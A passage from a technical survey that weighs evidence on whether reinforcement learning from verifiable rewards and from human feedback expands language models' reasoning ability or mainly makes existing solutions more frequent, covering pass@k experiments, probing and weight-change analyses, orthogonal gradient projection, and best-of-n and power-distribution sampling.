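The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The early loss also depended on the algorithm. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) had pass@256 scores between 69.2% and 69.7%, no lower than the base model's.

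Less varied answers account for part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems at high $k$ but still fewer than the base model. Surprisingly, a small KL penalty, which should keep the model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model, and the resulting model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. This shows that the test can detect expansion when it occurs. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write, whereas RLVR can reinforce such solutions only after the student writes them. However, the comparison used released models with different training data,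 so some of distillation's advantage may come from the amount of training.

### Counting only valid reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate these scores because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand, and their results suggest that guessing wasn't the main explanation. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems, and from the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing matters much less.

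Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (They are a different team from the one that studied misleading answers.) Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each solution several times.

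The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more informative because that competition took place after the base model's training data was collected. The gap was small on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and RLVR did not improve results on Minerva.

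So part of the base model's apparent strength at high $k$ came from bad reasoning, though how much depends on the judge. Wen, Liu and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so a base model that had a workable method but skipped steps could fail. They checked some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems by hand, but the results still rely on a small model's judgments of what counts as valid mathematics. Evidence from programming, which doesn't need such a judge, is mixed. Wen, Liu and colleagues cite another RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers found that its lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems persisted as the number of attempts grew.

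They also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for correct answers should improve reasoning. Let $v$ be the share of a model's attempts with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning ends in a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that invalid reasoning does. For a large group of attempts at the same problem, the average weights that GRPO gives to the two kinds are

$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-v)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-v(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

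where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of attempts reason validly, and valid and invalid reasoning reach the correct answer 90% and 10% of the time, the weights are about +1.46 and −0.36. Valid reasoning therefore becomes more common even though the checker never looks at it.

The theorem is compatible with the elicitation account. Under the theorem, training raises the share of valid reasoning when the model already produces some. If the model never reasons validly about a problem, GRPO has no valid attempt to reinforce.

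### Longer training and less familiar tasks

ProRL (2025), the recipe for long RLVR runs that periodically resets its reference model, was a more direct challenge. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model could explore. They trained for longer and reported success on tasks the starting model never solved. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the expansion in ability appeared on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly puzzles with letters laid out in two dimensions. Wen, Liu and colleagues note that ProRL's developers also acknowledged a drop in pass@k.

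Training length can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' longest run lost the most coverage. The kind of task probably matters too. *RL Grokking Recipe* tests this with families of synthetic problems designed to require strategies the model had not already learned. After training in stages, a model solved one family completely. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a new procedure, but not how often it does so in ordinary training on mathematics or code.

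Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that a model's familiarity with a task also explains several odd earlier findings, in which RLVR worked with random rewards, a single training problem, or updates from wrong answers only. Most of those experiments used Qwen models and mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues repeated them with Qwen2.5 7B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and added logic puzzles. They used pass@k before training to measure how well each model already handled each task. The table shows some of their results with different rewards. SynLogic is a collection of puzzles, and Operation is a set of problems that use newly defined mathematical operations.

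| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so Qwen's gain of nearly 17 points must come from abilities it already had. The other shortcuts followed the same pattern. Training on one well-chosen problem took Qwen to 65.2 on MATH500, and training only on wrong answers took it to 68.7. On SynLogic, the same two methods left it at 0.8 and 1.5.

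Qwen may have improved because it had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could do this for any Operation question, and both still gained from random rewards on that test. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that existing skill is enough to produce such gains without memorisation.

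Much of the evidence in this dispute, including most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, comes from Qwen models on mathematics. Almost any training brings out these models' existing mathematical skill, so this is a poor setting in which to look for new abilities. Qwen's rise on SynLogic from 1.5 to 42.6 looks more like learning, because it required correct rewards and many problems. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues report average accuracy after training, not high-$k$ comparisons, so this result doesn't establish that training added new abilities.

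### Problems gained and lost in one training run

Comparing total scores at high $k$ can hide gains, because a model that learns to solve 40 problems and loses 150 others looks as if it only lost 110. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, and at several points gave it 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other tests.

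The base model solved 711 of these problems at least once and never solved the other 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711, so the total fell to 597.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. RLVR typically samples eight attempts per problem at each update. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and a model with that rate would practically never fail 256 times in a row. More training on such a problem can improve pass@1 but can't improve pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the model's answers on a few solutions. On two of the tests, the last 15 training passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

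Another run updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Because every attempt was wrong, training never rewarded a correct answer and could only make the wrong answers less likely. The model therefore found more solutions because training had moved probability away from its common mistakes.

The losses in the main run are better established than the gains. Of the 70 problems gained after two passes, 43 had just one success in 256 attempts. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and two equal batches of attempts produce one success in total, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch, so another 256 attempts from the unchanged base model would probably also have solved some of the 265. Yuan, Chen and colleagues estimate the effect of chance with a formula, but sampling the base model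 again would have measured it directly.

Only three of the 38 problems gained by the end had five or more successes, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses of this size would be about equally common, so the net loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest evidence for real gains is that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, although this could also happen with a low, unchanged success rate.

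*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only about 0.2% to 10% of the time. For a problem with a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight attempts then get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the shared weights, and the model can lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it. Zhou reports that pass@256 on these problems fell by an average of 39 points across three runs.

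Zhou's numbers need independent confirmation. The paper counts 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 among all problems. Its scores for the base model and the first trained model at 1 and 256 attempts also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although the two teams trained for different numbers of steps. But the June results from Yuan, Chen and colleagues also place most losses among rarely solved problems. Of the 152 problems their model lost, 120 had fewer than five successes in 256 attempts before training, a rate below 2%.

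The same training run can easily produce gains on problems with no recorded successes and losses on rarely solved ones, because the two groups have similar success rates. Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 0.1% to 1% and lowers another's from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of solving the first within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%, and the chance of solving the second falls by the same amount. In most samples, the first problem will look newly solvable and the second will look no longer solvable. Training that shares strategies across problems, as in Liu's no-free-lunch theorem, would raise some success rates and lower others.

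Yuan, Chen and colleagues also tried a method that avoided these losses. It gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and ignores those with four or more. The resulting model matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose by 8.6 points, compared with 11.1 for ordinary GRPO. However, they ran each method only once, and the largest improvement at 256 attempts, 10 points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems.

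### What the test can establish

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. At 95% confidence, its success rate could be as high as 1.2%, and at that rate a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. Yue and colleagues also gave the base models no worked examples, so the models might have solved more problems with a better prompt.

It is hard to prove that reinforcement learning adds ability, and even harder to prove that it doesn't. The most convincing evidence that it does would be a trained model that often solves a task the base model fails thousands of times under good prompts. A rise from zero successes to one in 256 attempts is much weaker evidence. Even when a base model overtakes its trained version on average, the trained model may have improved on individual problems.

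Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer cares about pass@1, which almost tripled in the first table in this section. High $k$ matters to someone who can reliably recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with thorough tests. For that user, the trained model may fall noticeably behind its base model well before hundreds of attempts. In Yuan, Chen and colleagues' results on MATH-500, the GRPO model led its base model by 13 points at one attempt but trailed it from eight attempts onwards.

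### Whether gains in mathematics transfer

Pass@k on mathematics problems is weak evidence of general problem-solving ability. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding, planning and instruction following. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not transfer those gains to other areas. The researchers then trained Qwen3 14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. The versions trained with reinforcement learning generalised well, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities.

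Distillation from a stronger model expanded mathematical ability in Yue and colleagues' test, but it is a form of SFT and so may carry a greater risk to other abilities. This trade-off is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and data.

Other experiments show that gains from reinforcement learning do not always transfer to new kinds of problems. When Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single logic puzzle that it could sometimes solve, it improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. Training on the full set of puzzles raised Qwen's score on BBH, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, from 45.2 to 62.7, so the variety of training problems seems to affect how far the gains spread. Wen, Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that their model did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers,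 because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Some apparent transfer is also just better presentation of answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked box, instead of requiring it in the expected place, raised the base model's scores on every test. Training that teaches a model where to put its answer will therefore help on any benchmark with the same convention. Even real transfer doesn't show that an ability is new. If the base model already checked each step occasionally, for example, training it to do so more often could help in many subjects.

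### What carries over to preference training

All of these experiments rewarded verifiable answers, so their results apply to RLHF only where the two kinds of training work the same way. Both normally learn from answers the model writes itself, so neither can reward a solution the model never produces in training. Both also change weights the model uses for all problems, and Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. We can therefore reasonably expect RLHF to cause some loss at high $k$ too, though these experiments didn't measure it.

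The expectation that training will favour correct answers doesn't carry over to RLHF. The theorem of Wen, Liu and colleagues depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$, which is plausible when the reward is correctness. Under RLHF, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become the chances that raters approve of an answer with valid and invalid reasoning, respectively. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain valid reasoning, and raters approve of 60% of those but 70% of the others, which are more polished. The average weights are then about −0.17 for valid reasoning and +0.04 for invalid reasoning, so training makes valid reasoning rarer, and both pass@1 and pass@k could fall.

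The results with random rewards show that a rise in mathematics scores after RLHF needn't mean that the raters' judgements taught the model any mathematics. They don't show that an unreliable reward model does little harm, even on familiar tasks. Random errors tend to average out over many answers, but a reward model that gives higher scores to confident or lengthy answers makes the same error each time.

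RLHF and RLVR also differ on very hard problems. When all eight attempts are wrong, RLVR's checker rewards them equally, which gives GRPO no training signal. A reward model will usually score them differently, so RLHF still moves the model towards one of the wrong answers. This can build on partial progress that RLVR would miss if that answer is nearly right, but it can make the model worse at these problems if the answer is only the most persuasive.

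Human judgement may also have an advantage over a checker, which rewards correct answers equally whether or not the reasoning is sound. After 180 steps of RLVR, Wen, Liu and colleagues' model answered nearly all of its easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. They suggest human feedback as one way to correct this. That requires raters who can spot the flaw and a reward model that is given the reasoning. In Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage, the reward model was normally given only the final answer.

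## Measurements inside the network

Test scores can't show how a model produces its answers. A score could fall after preference training because the training damaged the model's reasoning, or because the model still reaches the same conclusions internally but gives different answers. Researchers have therefore looked inside open models for evidence that the parts changed by preference training can be separated from the parts used for problem solving. If they can, developers could change how a model behaves towards people without changing its reasoning.

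Researchers use three kinds of measurement. They can subtract a model's weights before training from its weights after training, which shows exactly what changed but not what the change does. They can also record activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text, and use them to train a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether a calculation contains an error. Finally, they can intervene, for example by copying part of a weight change or some activations from one version of a model into another. Only an intervention tests whether a change inside the model causes a change in its answers.

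### Sparse and low-rank changes

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning changes only a sparse subset of a model's weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random sparse subset can be enough for RLVR. If many different subsets work, the weights that change in an ordinary run need not form a separate module.

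Rounding may also explain some of the sparsity. In bfloat16, a common format for storing weights, neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so a stored weight of that size can look unchanged even if training moved it by 0.0001.

A change can also be simple in another sense, by having low rank. Any change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix is a sum of terms

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

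Each term detects one pattern $v_i$ in a layer's input and adds a multiple of one pattern $u_i$ to its output, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The rank is the number of terms. A rank-one change can alter every weight in the matrix, while a change to only the diagonal is sparse but can have full rank.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of reinforcement learning's effect the first term accounts for. They mostly studied models trained with RLVR on mathematics. For each weight matrix, they kept only the first term of the change, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average.

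That figure is a share of the final accuracy, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gains. The difference is modest in one example, where Qwen3 8B scored 62.3% on MATH-500 after 5% of a training run and 81.0% at the end. Reaching 99% of the final accuracy would mean recovering about 96% of the improvement after the 5% mark.

The scaling matters more, because in one run the first term made up only 19.3% of the size of the change, so scaling it up multiplied it by about five. The experiment therefore shows that a large change along one direction per matrix is enough. It doesn't show that the other directions did nothing, and some of them also improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues tested them alone. One direction per matrix still adds up to more than 200 directions in a model like Qwen3 8B.

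The result is also much weaker for preference training. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, is used here for RLVR.

| Training method | Average size of the weight change | First term only | Largest 50% of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.3% | 88.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| Distillation | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

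The DPO model learned from preferences between steps in mathematical solutions, so even this result is weak evidence about the effects of training on preferences for tone or harmlessness. Damage from the scaling probably caused the very low scores for SFT and distillation. An unmodified base model would surely do better than 2.5% of the SFT model's accuracy, but concentrating such a large change in one direction per matrix could easily break it.

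The table also shows that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. The DAPO change was about a thousandth the size of the SFT change, yet DAPO raised Qwen3 8B's average score on six reasoning tests from 35.5% early in training to 53.4%. A small weight change from RLHF would therefore not show that RLHF had left reasoning unaffected.

Other results from Cai and colleagues also support the elicitation account. When they gave base models the first 20 tokens, about one sentence, of the rank-one models' answers and let them continue, the base models came close to the accuracy of full training. In one example, the trained model opens by stating that the problem is about geometry and gets the right area, while the base model opens with a more textbook-like sentence and gets the area wrong. An opening like the trained model's contains no mathematics, so the base model must already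 have had most of what it needed to continue correctly.

They also trained Qwen3 4B to play Kuhn poker, a three-card betting game, against itself. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 45% early in training to 77%, and applying only the first term of each matrix's change gave the same 77%. Such a simple game can't have taught the model much competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have made existing skills more reliable, or helped the model finish and present its answers.

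### Dividing a preference update

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied preference training more directly in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with DPO or GRPO, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to add to them. The change to each matrix had a rank of at most 64.

A few terms came to dominate in all 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data. In the smallest model, the largest singular value grew from 0.0014 to 0.0170. But the change as a whole remained spread out, as its effective rank, roughly the number of terms that contribute meaningfully, only fell from 43.6 to 42.0.

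Zhang, Jin and colleagues called the 16 largest terms the head and the rest the tail, then tested each separately. They used DPO to train two versions of one model on synthetic problems with checkable answers. The training data favoured short, direct solutions for one version and multi-step solutions for the other. The table shows accuracy on problems like those in training and on problems that required more transfer.

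| Part of the change added to the base model | Direct version, familiar | Direct version, unfamiliar | Multi-step version, familiar | Multi-step version, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Head and tail | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

Adding the tail to the base model changes almost nothing, but adding it to the head raises the direct version's accuracy on familiar problems from 0.7% to 22.6%. The effects of the two parts are not additive, so testing them separately gives a misleading picture of what each contributes.

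One version's tail also cannot replace the other's. The scores of a model with the direct version's head and the multi-step version's tail differed by an average of only 3.4 points from those of the direct head alone, but by 18.3 points from those of the complete direct version. The head and tail had evidently adapted to each other during training, which makes it less likely that someone could cleanly remove one effect of preference training by deleting part of the weight change.

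The researchers also restricted the change to the head or the tail throughout training. Training with the head alone fell well short of full training. With the tail alone, the model's average scores matched the base model's to four decimal places on every group of tests. Deleting the 16 largest terms after every step probably left almost no change, so this result doesn't show what the smaller terms could have learned.

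The multi-step version also lost most of its accuracy on unfamiliar problems, while its head alone was twice as accurate as the base model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that the gains and losses of preference training may both come from how the weight change is organised. That is plausible, but the preferences here were about how to solve problems. The experiment splits a change to problem solving into two parts, so it can't show whether training a model to be polite or harmless would use different parts of the network.

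### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may contain information that doesn't reach its answer. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, used probes to test whether RLVR makes a model better at detecting mistakes internally or only improves its answers. They followed OLMo 2 1B through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K.

The model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain is three of the 128 test problems, so it is weak evidence of broader ability, but there is no sign of the loss that Yue and colleagues found in larger models.

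To study the model's reasoning, Bangera and Gupta inserted errors into correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them from the activations at a later step. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with an error above a random example without one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range small enough to be measurement noise. Two other kinds of error gave the same result.

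Another probe classified checkpoints as early or late. Its AUROC was 0.93 on activations at the final answer but little better than chance at the reasoning steps. The method can therefore detect changes from training, and those it detects are concentrated near the answer.

The paper's title claims more than this experiment can support. The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the experiment can't show any earlier change. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the period, and a similarly small improvement in error detection could be indistinguishable from noise. The probes also measure only whether the model represents a planted arithmetic mistake, so they would miss any improvement in how it chooses a method or uses the error signal it already has.

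*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares probes with models' answers, using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. The measure, $d'$, is 0 at chance, about 1 when a model ranks the true statement above its false partner 76% of the time, and 4.54 when it does so practically every time. It is negative when the model usually ranks the false statement higher.

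| What was measured | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the base model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe on the final model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Base model's answers | 0.80 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Answers after SFT | 3.36 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
| Final model's answers | 3.10 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Apertus base model usually ranked these statements in the wrong order, although a probe could recover the right answer from its activations every time. After SFT, the model ranked them all correctly. The information was already present before SFT, but on an ordinary test the improvement would look like a new ability to handle negation.

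The later stages, including DPO and reinforcement learning, changed these results very little, so the improvement came from SFT.

In the other task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Post-training made their answers worse, lowering $d'$ by an average of 0.34, even though probes could separate the two kinds of text well throughout. In most cases where Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the decline came with SFT.

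He then used activation patching, which replaces one model's activations at chosen positions in a prompt with those from another version. In Apertus, the base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 on textbook summaries and the SFT model had −0.04. Giving the SFT model the base model's activations halfway through the network made almost no difference when he patched the summary, but raised its score to 0.41 when he patched the question and answer cue that followed. By that depth, SFT had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question.

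This separation between representing and answering isn't complete. Laubrock copied the SFT version's activations for a negated statement into the OLMo 2 base model at layer 12 of 32, which transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how this model represented the statement, not just how it answered. In three other models, the same test transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

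Probes also find information that a model may never use. Classifiers based only on word frequencies separated human and AI chat messages slightly better than the typical probe ($d'$ of 1.73 against 1.35). The information was in the text, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model had inferred whether a human or an AI wrote a message. Negation is a better test because the model has to combine the wording with a fact about geography.

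Laubrock also tested how easily training can change a model's answers. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations raised OLMo 2's $d'$ on newspaper articles to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. But the same labels lowered its $d'$ on chat messages to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI-written news indicate the opposite in chats. Probes showed little change in how the model represented the texts. Training can therefore improve or damage a model's answers without much change to the information inside it, so intact representations don't guarantee that preference training has preserved problem-solving ability.

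### Making alignment updates orthogonal

Some training methods try to create the separation between alignment and capability deliberately. Orthogonal gradient projection removes from each alignment update the part that would change a capability score. If $a$ is the gradient of the alignment objective and $g$ is the gradient of the capability score, the model takes a step along

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\, g$$

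which is at right angles to $g$.

In a hypothetical model with two weights, capability rises with the first weight, so its gradient is $g = (1, 0)$, and the alignment gradient is $a = (-0.6, 0.8)$. A step of 0.1 times $a$ improves alignment by 0.1 and lowers capability by 0.06. Projection removes the first component, leaving $a' = (0, 0.8)$. A step of 0.1 times $a'$ leaves capability unchanged and improves alignment by 0.064, which is 64% of the original gain. In general, the share retained is $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection leaves nothing, and the two goals directly conflict at that point.

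Projection can also prevent capability gains. With $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the ordinary step would improve capability by 0.06, and the projected step would not. For example, RLHF raised Nemotron-Cascade's programming score, and strict projection against a programming gradient could have prevented some of that gain. A developer who just wants to avoid losses can project only when $a \cdot g$ is negative.

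The guarantee holds only for small steps, because gradients change as the weights do. Suppose capability is actually $w_1 - 2w_2^2$. At the starting point $(0, 0)$ its gradient is still $(1, 0)$, and one projected step lowers capability by only 0.013. After ten steps in the same direction, $w_2$ is 0.8 and capability has fallen by 1.28, although a calculation from the original gradient would give no change. Recomputing the gradient during training reduces this error.

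A real model also has many capabilities, each with its own gradient. The usual approach is to collect gradients from a set of reference tasks and remove the component of the alignment update that lies in the space they span. This protects tasks that resemble the reference set, but abilities the set doesn't cover can still degrade.

Orthogonal subspace methods assign different directions in the weights to different purposes. *O-Edit* (2024), for example, uses them to make successive edits to a language model. One way to protect existing behaviour is to choose a weight change $\Delta W$ such that $\Delta W h = 0$ for every input $h$ that a layer receives on the protected tasks. The layer's output for those inputs then stays exactly the same, however large the change. The output may still change if edits to earlier layers alter the inputs, and a very varied set of protected tasks may leave few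 directions free for new changes.

If these methods preserve capability while still improving alignment, some of the alignment tax is avoidable. That wouldn't mean ordinary RLHF is orthogonal to capability, because projection would have nothing to remove if it were.

A near-zero cosine between an ordinary RLHF update and a capability gradient wouldn't settle the question either. Two random directions in a space with 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. The effect on the score also depends on the lengths of both vectors, so it can be noticeable even when the cosine is tiny.

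For a better test, researchers could take checkpoints from just before and just after RLHF, gradually add the full weight change to the earlier one, and measure scores on many separate tasks along the way. Flat scores on every task would be good evidence for the geometric claim, while rises and falls that cancelled in the average would count against it. Stage-by-stage releases such as OLMo's make this possible for small open models. The largest model Cai and colleagues studied had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues, Bangera and Gupta, and Laubrock used none above 12 billion, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to frontier models.

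## Gains from spending more computation on an unchanged model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a developer might get a similar effect by using more computation on each question without changing the weights. The model can reason for longer, or write many answers from which a program or another model picks one. These methods test the elicitation account fairly directly because the weights don't change, so any improvement has to come from abilities the model already had or from whatever picks the answer.

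### Longer reasoning, voting, search and revision

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few examples of worked reasoning in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. The model reads each step when it writes the next, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones. Davidson and colleagues note that on GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the performance of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did.

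Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model reaches the right one 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes lower its accuracy to 32% and 15%. Voting needs no judge, but it helps only when the right answer is the most common one. It needs answers that can match exactly, which suits numbers better than proofs or programs.

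In Tree of Thoughts, a search method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, the model proposes several next steps at each stage of an answer, rates how promising each one looks, and continues from the best, backing up if a path fails. One of their tests was the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used over 100 times as much computation as a single chain of thought.

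In revision, the model criticises its own answer and writes a new one. This is clearly useful when the criticism draws on new information, such as the output of a failed test. Without new information, the model has to find its own mistake, and its first answer may bias the second.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ is the closest of these methods to preference training. The model generates $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

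To see how far this moves the model's distribution, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If ties are rare, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by that amount. With $n = 16$, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, those at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and those at the median about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the original model is

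$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the selected answers. For $n = 16$ this gives $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many samples one draws, because selection can at most return the better answer every time. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an answer among its $n$ samples.

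The factor $u^{n-1}$ also shows why best-of-n imitates preference training. It equals $\exp((n-1)\log u)$, which is the factor in the exact RLHF optimum when the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. Best-of-16 therefore gives the same distribution as KL-penalised training with a rank-based reward and $\beta$ of about 0.07, without changing any weights. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or exceeded RL's win rate at the same divergence.

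The main difference between best-of-n sampling and preference training is that whoever runs the model must do the extra sampling for every question, whereas the developer does the training once, in advance. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $n$. At the exact optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, preference training would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to about 2%. An unchanged model would need about 22,000 samples per question to match that, while the trained model would need no extra samples. Developers can also build the benefit of selection into the weights by fine-tuning a model on its own best-of-n answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

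### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Best-of-n still needs a reward model or a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, removed that as well and used only the model's own probabilities. If RL merely concentrates a base model on answers it already considers likely, they reasoned, it should be possible to write down the concentrated distribution and sample from it. They chose the power distribution,

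$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a complete answer. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the RLHF optimum again, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/3$.

Sampling at a low temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution, because temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately rather than those of whole answers. Suppose a model gives one answer beginning with A a probability of 40%, and three answers beginning with B a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the A answer a weight of 0.16 against a total of 0.12 for the others, so its share rises to 57%. Squaring the first-token probabilities instead gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, so A's share falls to 31%. Compared with low temperature,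 the power distribution favours openings that lead to one very likely continuation over openings with many mediocre ones.

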